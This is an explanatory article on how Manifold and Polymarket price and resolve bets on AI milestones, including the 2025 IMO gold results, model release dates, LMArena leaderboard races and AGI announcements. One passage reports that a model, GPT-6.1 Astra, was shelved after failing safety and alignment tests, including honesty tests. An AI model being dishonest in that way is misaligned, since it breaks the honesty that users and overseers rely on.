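# Manifold and Polymarket bets on AI milestones and how they were settled

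## How the two sites price and settle a bet

Prediction markets are exchanges where people bet on questions about the future, and observers read the price of a bet as a forecast. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold, one of the best known, in December 2021. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket. Since 2022, traders on these sites have bet on many AI milestones, such as whether a model would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whether a company would release a new model by a given date, which lab would top a leaderboard, and whether anyone would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. How useful a price is as a forecast depends on how the bet works and who decides which side has won.

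### What a price means

Both sites sell shares in an answer. A Yes share pays 1 (a dollar on Polymarket, one unit of play money on Manifold) if the answer is Yes, and nothing if it is No. A No share does the reverse. Suppose Yes shares in "Will an AI win Olympiad gold this year?" cost 50 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. A hundred shares cost her $50, and she values them at 0.6 × $100 = $60, so she expects to make $10. Her buying pushes the price up, and she has a reason to keep buying until it reaches 60 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 40% has a similar reason to buy No, which pushes the price down. The price stops moving when no one with money to spend expects to profit from moving it, which is why a price of 55 cents can be read as a 55% chance. Manifold uses much the same example to teach newcomers in its FAQ.

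Reading the price as a probability fails when few people trade. On an order book, buyers and sellers post the prices they will accept. Analysts usually take the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell as the probability, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026). If those offers are 20 cents and 60 cents, the midpoint is 40%, even though nobody has agreed to trade at 40 cents.

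Waiting distorts prices too, which matters especially for AI questions because they often run for years. If a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and a stake in the market earns nothing, a dollar in two years is worth about 92 cents to him today (1/1.04² ≈ 0.925). He therefore won't pay more than 92 cents for a Yes share on a question that closes in two years, even if he is certain of Yes. Nor will he pay more than 92 cents for a No share if he is certain of No, which leaves Yes at around 8%. An 8% price on a distant milestone may therefore mean that hardly anyone expects it. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a Manifold user who ran into this problem and noticed how hard it is for prices to get close to 100%. Manifold's remedy, in the older version of its FAQ, was a daily loan of 2% of whatever a trader still had locked up in a bet. Someone who bet Ṁ1,000 (Ṁ is the sign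 for mana, the site's play money) got Ṁ20 back the next day, Ṁ19.60 the day after, and about half of the stake within five weeks.

Fees distort a price by about a cent at most, less than the eight cents or so that a two-year wait can take off it. As of November 2026, Polymarket charges only the "taker", the trader who accepts another trader's posted offer. The fee is C × r × p × (1 − p), where C is the number of shares, p is the price and r is a rate that depends on the subject, 0.05 for technology. The fee on a hundred shares at 50 cents is $1.25, so buying at that price makes sense only if the taker thinks the chance is above 51.25%. At 95 cents, the fee on a hundred shares falls to 24 cents.

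### Manifold

When James, Stephen and Austin presented their site on the Effective Altruism Forum, they stressed two departures from older prediction markets. Anyone can write a question, and the person who wrote it decides how it resolves. (Resolution is the decision that the answer is Yes, No or N/A, after which the site pays out the bets.)

A trader on Manifold can bet without waiting for someone to take the other side. A program called an automated market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and always has some for sale, at a price that rises as people buy. Under the rule Manifold adopted in March 2022, described in its *Guide to Market Types*, every trade must leave unchanged a weighted geometric mean of the number of Yes shares and the number of No shares in the pool. For a market that opens at 50%, this keeps the product of the two numbers constant.

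Suppose the pool holds 50 Yes and 50 No shares, a product of 2,500, and a trader bets Ṁ50 on Yes. The program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 new shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, which now holds 100 of each. It then gives the trader 75 Yes shares, which leaves 25 Yes and 100 No and brings the product back to 2,500. The new price is the No shares' fraction of the pool, 100/125, or 80%, so the bet has moved the forecast by 30 points. With 5,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the same bet would have moved the forecast to 50.5%.

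The default pool in the older FAQ was 50 mana, so this is roughly what a new market looks like before anyone else bets. Manifold adds Ṁ20 to the pool for each of the first 50 traders, according to its *Guidance for running a market*. With only three traders, the pool is still so small that the price mostly reflects the opinion of whoever bet last.

Manifold lets a market's author use their own judgment when settling it. The founders wanted this because it lets people ask questions no outside source could settle, such as whether the author will enjoy the metaverse in 2023 (the FAQ's example). An author can also settle a market at a percentage, or cancel it by choosing N/A. Cancelling undoes the trades, so everyone gets their mana back, and people who had already sold at a profit lose that profit, which can push their balance below zero. Manifold's staff originally intervened only in unusual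 cases. In a newer version of the FAQ, Manifold warns that it may overrule resolutions that break its community guidelines. Its rules also allow other people to resolve a market when the author has become inactive and the answer is obvious.

For some months in late 2024 and early 2025, Manifold users could win cash. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, staff picked certain questions and opened a second version of each, called a sweepstakes market, on the same page and with the same wording. This version used a separate currency, "sweepcash", and Americans in most states could exchange their winnings for dollars. The question's author still resolved the mana version, while Manifold's staff resolved the cash version. The market on Olympiad gold had a cash version, which was cancelled. In March 2025 Stephen Grugett told investors that Manifold had shut the scheme down because US regulators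 had become less strict with its competitors and too few people used it. He said he wanted the site to become the leading platform for AI forecasting, and that its active users included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The shutdown also led to a dispute over wording. A Manifold market asked on which dates real-money betting there would be possible for a majority of American adults. On 1 March 2025 some sweepstakes markets would still be trading, but the company had stopped issuing sweepcash, so only people who already held some could bet. It was unclear whether that counted as "possible". The market's creator planned to resolve that date N/A because they thought most of the trading on it had been about the ambiguity.

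### Polymarket and the UMA oracle

Polymarket's staff write the questions, and users trade with each other through an order book. Each market has written rules, called resolution criteria, that specify the source to consult, the end date and how to treat edge cases. Polymarket warns traders to read these rules first because the rules, not the title, determine how the market resolves.

The company leaves the verdict to others. It uses the UMA oracle, a system run on a blockchain, which presumes that a proposed answer is right unless somebody stakes money on its being wrong:

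1. A proposer submits an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. Anyone who proposes wrongly or too early loses it.
2. For two hours, anybody can challenge the answer by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves and each winning share pays $1.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which again stands if it goes unchallenged.
4. A second challenge sends the question to the holders of UMA's own crypto token. They argue on Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about another 48, with the whole dispute taking four to six days.

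UMA keeps a list of addresses with a record of accurate proposals, and Polymarket chooses which markets to restrict to those addresses, although its documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) put the list at 177 addresses that November and reported that disputes had fallen by 68% in the first month of enforcement. This is UMA's own count over a short period, but such a large drop suggests that many earlier disputes came from careless proposals rather than hard questions.

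Hard questions go to the vote, which is counted by token, not by person. Voters on the winning side receive a share of the tokens that the losing side had committed. This rewards agreeing with the majority, so it encourages truthful voting, as intended, only if voters expect most others to vote truthfully. Voters may also hold bets on the market they are judging. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, and that in roughly one dispute in five at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

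In June 2026, Polymarket traders disputed a bet largely over the word "permanent". The bet was on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. An agreement qualified if it stated explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, but not if it was explicitly temporary. Just before the deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that the memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" and also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Holders of Yes shares cited the first clause, and holders of No shares cited the second. The No holders also objected that the formal signing came only on 17 June. That day, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would go back to bombing if he didn't like the memorandum.

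By then voting was under way, and more than 99% of the voting power was for Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The market resolved Yes. People who had lost money threatened to sue. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that one of them, Omer Aganihu, calculated that seven of the 565 participants had controlled 50.3% of the votes. If the 99% held to the end, nearly all the other votes also went to Yes, so the seven didn't outvote the rest. But smaller holders may have seen where the vote was heading and voted Yes to avoid losing tokens.

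Trading continues during a dispute, so the price becomes a forecast of the arbitrators' vote. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, pointed out that traders can in effect bet on how the arbitrators will rule.

Polymarket can add a clarification after trading has begun, as long as it keeps to the question's basic intent. It did so in another dispute that month, over whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, and the market resolved No, The Block reported. An AI lab that reaches a milestone in December and publishes it in January would raise the same problem.

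### Where a bet on AI can go wrong

A trader can lose a bet on an AI milestone in three ways, only the first of which is a mistake about AI. She may be wrong about the event, because the model did better or worse than she expected. She may be right about the model but lose on the wording, for example because the rules require a public release and the lab only gave a demonstration. Or the judge, whether a Manifold author or the holders of a majority of UMA tokens, may read the rules in a way she had good reason not to expect.

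More careful wording only partly helps. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the more precisely an author tries to specify the criteria, the more likely the criteria are to diverge from the headline question, which is the one people wanted answered. Looser criteria stay closer to that question but leave more to the judge.

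### Scoring the forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If prices are well calibrated, about 70% of markets priced at 70% resolve Yes.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. A price of 80% scores 0.04 if the market resolves Yes and 0.64 if it resolves No, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Both measures compare prices with the market's resolution, so if a market is resolved incorrectly, traders who had the facts right are scored as having forecast badly.

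The base rate is the share of a group of markets that resolved Yes. If 10 of 100 markets resolved Yes, someone who answered 10% to every question would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Manifold's *Calibration* page describes a score between 0.1 and 0.2 as very good. That description is reasonable for questions split evenly between Yes and No, but in the group with 10 Yes answers in 100, a score in that range would be worse than answering 10% every time.

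## Olympiad gold, 2022 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual exam for the world's best high school mathematicians. Contestants get three problems and 4.5 hours on each of two days. Graders score each written proof out of 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score, but bets on whether an AI would do this didn't all pay out the same way.

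### A disagreement worth one bit

The best-known Olympiad market began with an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. In November 2021 they looked for a question that they would disagree on and that would be answered within a few years. They chose the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that wins Olympiad gold. Yudkowsky put the chance of this by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano at first thought it was out of the question, but settled on 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year, usually the sixth under his rule.

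Christiano published both forecasts in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The stake was reputation. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit".

An observer who at first trusts the two men equally should, by Bayes' rule, shift trust in proportion to the probability each man gave to what happened. If an AI wins gold, the ratio is 16 to 8, so the observer should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, which is a shift of one bit (log₂ 2 = 1). If no AI wins gold, the ratio is 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1, which is a shift of about an eighth of a bit. Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought gold unlikely.

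One commenter thought a doubling was far too generous for forecasts that neither man had spent much time on, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, but he still expected a gold medal to change his own views a good deal. It might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

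Austin Chen of Manifold set up a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, for anyone who wanted to bet along. It quoted Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts and added one rule, that it would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early prices were far above both forecasts. A commenter on Christiano's post reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%, considered this a bargain, and expected to have the mana tied up for years. If one person could move the price by 18 points, few people were trading, so the high early price is weak evidence that anyone knew better than Christiano and Yudkowsky.

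### The price rises and falls

On 25 July 2024 the price stood at about 69%. Google DeepMind had just announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, which earned a silver-medal standard and was one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the systems worked on some of them for up to three days, help that contestants don't get.

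The price was still around 70% that September, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By early 2025, after OpenAI had announced the stronger o3, the price was between 81% and 85%. One trader couldn't see why o3 had raised the price so much, since both o1 and o3 had trouble writing rigorous proofs.

Evidence for that objection arrived in the spring, when researchers gave leading language models the problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which helps select the American team, and graded the full proofs. The models scored under 5%. One trader attributed the low scores to developers training the models mostly on problems with short final answers, which let them take shortcuts in the reasoning. Some traders also suspected that the IMO would pick problems that are hard for AI, and one took remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao in a podcast interview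 to mean that AI couldn't finish in time.

By 12 July 2025, three days before the exam, the price had fallen to 45%. About 2,900 people had traded in Chen's market by then, so one stray bet can't explain the fall. The market's loose wording can't explain it either, because the price fell about as much in a second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which had strict rules throughout. The AI had to solve the 2025 problems within the contestants' time limits, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month. The price in this second market was 77% on 31 January, 51% on 24 May, 44% on 1 July and 38% on 9 July. Most of the fall in both markets probably came from doubts about AI.

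Traders thought unreleased systems were the most likely to win gold. The market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which excluded those systems, was at 12% on 4 July, although only nine people had bet on it. Outsiders had little evidence of what the labs had built privately. Google gave one public clue in May when it announced that Deep Think, a new version of Gemini, had solved a fairly hard USAMO problem, but the price kept falling. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company's gold-medal result was so recent that it surprised even many of his colleagues.

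### What would count as gold

Traders argued about what they were betting on while the price moved. Christiano had written about an AI "built before the IMO". Yudkowsky had noticed that the Grand Challenge required entrants to release their AI as open source before the exam. He considered this a foolish obstacle, so he stood by his 16% for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Chen used "by 2025" in his title until 25 July 2024, when he changed it to "by the end of 2025".

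The difference mattered because solutions appear online almost as soon as the exam ends. A model finished in December could have learned them in training, and its makers might be unable to show that it hadn't. In the market's comments in spring 2025, one trader expected this to happen and thought the rules favoured Yes, because only one of the two men had to be persuaded. Chen had already confirmed that the market would resolve Yes even if they disagreed, though he would first give them time to discuss it. Yudkowsky told traders that he expected the two of them to work out who had won, and hoped they would explain it in enough detail to resolve the market.

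Others asked whether a new model could settle the bet by solving the 2024 problems, as long as it hadn't been trained on them. Christiano said in early 2025 that he would now judge the bet only by that year's exam.

Meanwhile, Manifold's staff had resolved the cash version of the market N/A on 9 December 2024, but the mana version continued with the same text. A trader who asked why was told that the resolution criteria were "not really good enough" and that staff had added the cash version in haste.

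Shortly before the 2025 exam, Christiano said he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the 2025 problems to get gold. The proofs could be in ordinary or formal language. Only complete solutions would count, as in the Grand Challenge, but he would accept a lab's own grading if it looked defensible.

He gave the AI 4.5 hours for each day's problems. If a lab reported times only for the problems its AI had solved, he would assume that the AI had divided its time equally among the problems still unsolved. Suppose it solved one problem almost at once, solved a second after two hours of work, and never solved the third. Dividing 4.5 hours equally between the last two gives each 2.25 hours, so the second solution would count, but it wouldn't if it had taken three hours.

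An AI counted as "built before the IMO" only if its software and computers existed beforehand and someone had already chosen which version to run. A lab couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold. Christiano would give a lab the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the exam, and would grow more suspicious after that.

Christiano hoped that he and Yudkowsky would both use "before the IMO" as the deadline. If labs could have attempted the 2025 problems until December, he would have put the chance at 10% instead of 8%. He wouldn't think it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on such a late attempt, since they would have been predicting different events and Chen's market would probably resolve Yes.

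### Five problems out of six

Little of this planning mattered in the end. Contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, and OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. An experimental language model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs and agreed on full marks for five problems, giving a total of 35 points, exactly the gold threshold.

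Google DeepMind followed on Monday with a version of Deep Think that also scored 35 points, from the same five problems, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The IMO's own graders had marked Google's proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. Each model had five complete solutions, so there was no partial credit to dispute.

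OpenAI had arranged its own grading, though, and neither lab had described its methods in advance. Tao declined to comment on any such result. He pointed out that extra time, or submitting only the best of several attempts, could lift a team from below bronze to gold.

Chen's market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Christiano then confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market resolved Yes. The Mathematical Olympiad option in a smaller Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, had also resolved Yes by 22 July.

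For a Yes outcome, Christiano's 8% has a Brier score of (1 − 0.08)² = 0.85, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71, and the market's price of 45% scores 0.30. All three are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by answering 50%. The market's price of 82% in early 2025 scores 0.03, so its forecast was much better six months before the exam than three days before it. But a single result can't show that 45% was unreasonable, because events with a 45% chance happen nearly half the time.

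Christiano's other forecast came out well. Neither model solved problem 6, so his 4% for the hardest problem scores 0.0016. (AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but that one was algebra, and in such a case his rule treated problem 3, on combinatorics, as the hardest.)

### The same gold under other rules

People who bet on gold did badly in Polymarket's "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?" market, which attracted 929 traders and about $1 million. Its rules first stated that it would resolve Yes if any AI got a gold medal by 31 December. They then named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and stated that the market would resolve Yes if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Despite the July results, Yes shares last traded at 0.1 cents and No shares at 99.9 cents, so traders must have been almost certain of a No.

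Both sources are contests for open systems. Entrants to the Grand Challenge are supposed to publish their AI before the first day of the exam, and the AIMO Prize, backed by the trading firm XTX Markets, is for openly shared models. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so neither company could win, however well its model did. Confirmation from the IMO's president didn't help the Yes side either, because the IMO wasn't one of the named sources.

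Kalshi, another real-money exchange, relied on the same judges for its market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, naming the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets to verify the outcome. In spring 2025 a trader on Manifold said that the real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI. If so, much of the 40-point gap reflected different rules rather than disagreement about AI progress.

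Polymarket reused the same wording for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025), which opened in November 2025. In June 2026 Yes shares were selling for 82 cents, but the trades were tiny and a single account was buying No in almost all of them. By 23 August, after the July Olympiad, the price had dropped to 22 cents. Traders more likely doubted that either named source would recognise a winner by 31 December than that AI could reach gold, which two labs had done a year earlier. But only about $10,000 was traded in nine months, so a handful of people could have produced both prices.

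The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July 2025. A Yes resolution required evidence that people outside the lab had been able to run the model and produce the solutions. The market's creator, Lovre, relied on tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competition problems. None of the public models it tested came close to gold.

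A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just reported a gold-level result with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use. Their method has a model draft a proof, check it for errors and revise it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, a later version of the work, also applies the method to Grok 4 and GPT-5. Lovre replied to the trader that the researchers had given Gemini hints and sampled one solution 20 times. People who already know the solutions can steer a model towards them, perhaps without meaning to. Lovre promised to refund Yes bettors twice what they would have won if the same prompting method, with the same models, also reached gold or close to it on the 2026 problems. This would be a fair test because nobody could have fitted the prompts to problems that didn't exist yet.

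### How much the gold showed

Before the 2025 exam, the research group Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that medals "are a fickle metric". Its follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the models solved five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000.

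AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and Deep Think solved one rated 30 in May 2025. The exam therefore had no problems between those AI could already solve and those far beyond it. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the models produced five proofs without gaps while allowed only one submission per problem.

If Epoch AI is right, bets on gold were partly bets on which problems the IMO would choose. Both models might have solved only four problems if the third had been harder. Christiano made a similar point in 2022, when he explained that he had raised his forecast for gold during the 2021 exchange because a machine would have several chances at an easy year.

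The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the scores themselves might not be very impressive, given how easy the third problem was. But he was struck that general-purpose language models had earned them without tools, a year after DeepMind had needed specialised systems and days of computing. He expected the same methods to improve reasoning in other fields. He thought Tao's objections mattered mainly for comparing models, since almost no high school student could reach gold even with most of the extra help Tao described.

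His argument depends on how general the methods were, and in July 2025 most of the evidence on this was OpenAI's own description of its methods. Google had given its model a collection of worked solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. Christiano had also considered this outcome, writing in 2022 that gold without the hardest problem would move his views in the same direction, but by less.

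## Release dates, top-ranked models, AGI announcements and Turing tests, 2023 to 2026

Traders put about $1 million into Polymarket's bet on Olympiad gold in 2025. That December, they put ten times as much into a bet on which day OpenAI would release its next leading model. Checking a release date doesn't require a panel of mathematicians, but the rules still have to specify which model counts and who must be able to use it.

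### Release dates

Polymarket usually splits a release question into several deadlines, each with its own Yes and No shares. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI revealed that its next major model was called Astra, and *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) opened on Polymarket the same day. The table shows the market's prices on 14 August. A model released by 31 August also counts as released by 15 September, so the price for each deadline includes the chance of an earlier release. Subtracting the previous deadline's price gives the implied chance of a release between the two deadlines.

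| Deadline | Price of Yes | Chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | 1% |
| 31 August | 13% | 12% |
| 15 September | 40% | 27% |
| 30 September | 78% | 38% |
| 31 October | 89% | 11% |
| Later or never | | 11% |

A trader can also bet that a release will fall between two deadlines. If she buys Yes on 30 September for 78 cents and No on 15 September for 60 cents, she spends $1.38. If OpenAI releases Astra between the two dates, both shares pay and she gets $2. Otherwise only one pays and she gets $1. She is therefore risking 38 cents to win 62, as if she had bought a 38-cent share in a release in the second half of September. The same pair of trades keeps the Yes price for the later deadline from staying below the price for the earlier one, because the pair would then cost less than $1 and always pay at least $1.

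These interval forecasts are less reliable than the prices used to calculate them. If one price is three cents too high and the other is three cents too low, the interval forecast is off by six cents. Only about $13,000 had been traded on the 15 September deadline by then.

Even so, the intervals can reveal a change that isn't visible from a single deadline. By 19 August the price for 15 September had risen to 59%, while the price for 30 September had slipped to 72%, according to *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒. The chance of a release in the second half of September had therefore dropped from 38% to 13%, mostly because traders now expected Astra sooner. Someone watching only the later deadline would have thought traders had become slightly more pessimistic. Traders on Myriad, a smaller prediction market, put the chance of a release in the week from 31 August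 to 6 September at about 39%.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within that week. Only a limited set of organisations could use it at first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Polymarket's rules required access for the general public and excluded closed betas, so it was the wider rollout, not the 3 September launch, that met the conditions for a Yes. The delay probably made no difference to bets on the 15 September deadline, which was twelve days after the launch, but it would have mattered to anyone betting on the exact day.

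Traders also had to predict what the model would be called. On 15 August, the price tracker Orrery listed Yes shares at 21 cents, implying a 21% chance, in a separate Polymarket question on whether "GPT-6" would be out by 15 September. The Astra question with the same deadline had stood at 40% the day before. If both prices were accurate, traders saw only about an even chance that Astra would be called GPT-6 if it came out in time. But Orrery listed no recent trades in the GPT-6 question and a wide gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, so most of the difference may be noise.

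Polymarket sometimes divides the calendar into windows instead, so at most one answer can be right and the prices should add up to no more than 100%. In Polymarket Explorer's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?*, a listing from before that model came out in 2026, the prices of the seven open windows add up to 130%. Buying No in all seven at those prices would cost $5.70 and pay at least $6. In a busy market, traders would quickly take that profit of at least 30 cents. But each window had attracted less than $1,000, and the listed prices were probably midpoints at which nobody was offering to trade.

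#### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. In the market on the day of the next release, recorded in Accrue's *What day will OpenAI release a new frontier model?*, the share for 11 December paid out, and that one date accounted for $9.2 million of the $10.1 million traded. The rules counted GPT-5.2 by name, as a successor to GPT-5.1. They excluded cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini and versions tuned for one task, such as GPT-5.1-codex for programming. Without these exclusions, traders could have claimed a payout for almost any product update. (Four accounts that had bet on a release by 13 December made over $13,000 between them, which Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, reported among the trades that looked suspicious.)

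Another 1,184 people traded in Polymarket Explorer's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by December 9?* The market defined a frontier model in much the same way, and GPT-5.2 came out two days too late for Yes to win.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and prices behaved differently for near and distant release deadlines. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price of a bet on release by 23 April was 64% a week earlier and rose to 93% after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Much of the rise came on 22 April, when the price jumped from 61% to 86% (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). The price for release by 30 June had meanwhile been about 95%. Traders were already nearly sure that GPT-5.5 would arrive by summer, so they learned about the release day from the leak, but hardly anything about AI progress.

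Manifold's questions can be looser. Mantic copied *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?* from a very small Manifold market. The question required only an official announcement, whether or not anyone could use the model, and stood at 88% on 23 December 2025. Any new member of the GPT-5 family counted, so GPT-5.5 met the criteria two months before the deadline.

#### The model that OpenAI shelved

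Polymarket opened *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch. The first prices were 29% for a release by 31 October and 74% for one by 31 December, but only one dollar had been traded, so they reflected hardly anyone's forecast.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company cancelled the launch at the end of September because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. A trader who knew in early September that 6.1 would never come out might have bet No on both deadlines, and would have lost the second bet.

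The "+" in the title meant that any publicly available model qualified if its name included "Astra" and its version number was 6.1 or higher. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Under the rules, the October question is therefore a No and the December question is a Yes, even though OpenAI shelved the model most traders probably had in mind. GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, wouldn't have qualified because the rules excluded the Sol line.

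The wording worked fairly well for tracking how quickly OpenAI improves its best model, since it matters little for that purpose whether the company skips a version number. But the December price was not a forecast that GPT-6.1 would pass its safety tests, and a Yes resolution is not evidence that it did.

### The best model on the last day of the month

Every month Polymarket runs a market on which company has the best AI model and settles it using the LMArena leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena type in a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into an Arena score for each model. The scale works like chess ratings. If one model scores d points above another, users should prefer its answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51.4% of the votes, so a difference that few users would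 notice can decide the market.

People also tend to vote for long answers with many headings and lists. A setting called style control estimates how much of a model's success comes from length and formatting, and adjusts the scores accordingly. Polymarket's main monthly markets use the scores with style control off.

In 2025, the winner of each monthly bet on which company had the best AI model was the company with the highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time on the last day of the month. Ties went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* records these rules for October 2025. For the end of 2026, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses leaderboard rank first. If models share a rank, the higher score wins, including any decimals in the underlying data that the table doesn't show. If the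 scores are also equal, alphabetical order decides.

Suppose three companies have these (invented) scores:

| Company | Score shown, style control off | Unrounded score | Score shown, style control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1493 | 1493.2 | 1489 |
| Google | 1500 | 1499.6 | 1478 |
| xAI | 1500 | 1500.4 | 1470 |

Google and xAI are tied at 1500 in the table that visitors see. Under the 2025 rules, Google wins because it comes first alphabetically. Under the 2026 rules, if the two also share first rank, xAI wins by 0.8 points. With the same models, a market that used style control would resolve to Anthropic.

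Putting rank first should rarely affect the payout. LMArena has given models the same rank when there were too few votes to separate them clearly. The model with the highest score can't be clearly worse than any other, so it always has at least a share of first place, and the score then breaks the tie in its favour. The new rules mainly prevent ties from being settled alphabetically when the models' scores differ in their hidden decimals.

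Google won the October 2025 market, on which people traded $4.7 million. It also won a parallel market for December 2025, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, which had style control on. In the October market, traders put $1.1 million into whether Microsoft would come first and only $417,000 into whether Google would. Many of them probably bought No on Microsoft at just under a dollar to earn a tiny, almost certain profit, since few can have thought it was the main contender. Large sums in a market like this therefore don't imply that traders disagree or that they have studied the models.

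The outcome also depends on the ranking at the deadline, so a company can lead for thirty days and lose if a rival overtakes it on the thirty-first. A model that enters the leaderboard that afternoon is too late to count. The price therefore reflects forecasts of both model quality and release dates. In early June 2026, Yes shares in Anthropic for the end of that month cost 85 cents. This implied a 15% chance that Anthropic would not finish first, either because a rival already had a better model ready or because voters would change their minds about the existing ones.

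A Manifold market asked more broadly whether another company's language model would "strongly" surpass OpenAI's by the end of 2025. The creator, whose comments Mantic preserves, required a clear win, not a tie or a narrow lead. The previous year's version had gone OpenAI's way although Anthropic's Claude was a few points ahead, because OpenAI hadn't released anything for a while. Traders learned only three weeks before the deadline, when GPT-5.2 arrived in December, that the creator would grade OpenAI more strictly because it now had the newest model. The creator said they would judge language ability as a whole, without giving any benchmark a fixed weight, and could resolve Yes if experts generally agreed that GPT-5.2 was inferior to Gemini or Claude.

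### Announcing AGI

Polymarket's AGI markets resolve on whether OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. A Yes bet loses if OpenAI builds AGI but doesn't announce it, and pays out if OpenAI does announce it, even if every outside expert disagrees.

The 2025 market would resolve Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announced by 31 December that the company had created AGI. About a thousand people traded $358,000 on it, and the last Yes shares sold for 0.1 cents, according to Polymarket Explorer. Polymarket then used the same wording for a later market, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

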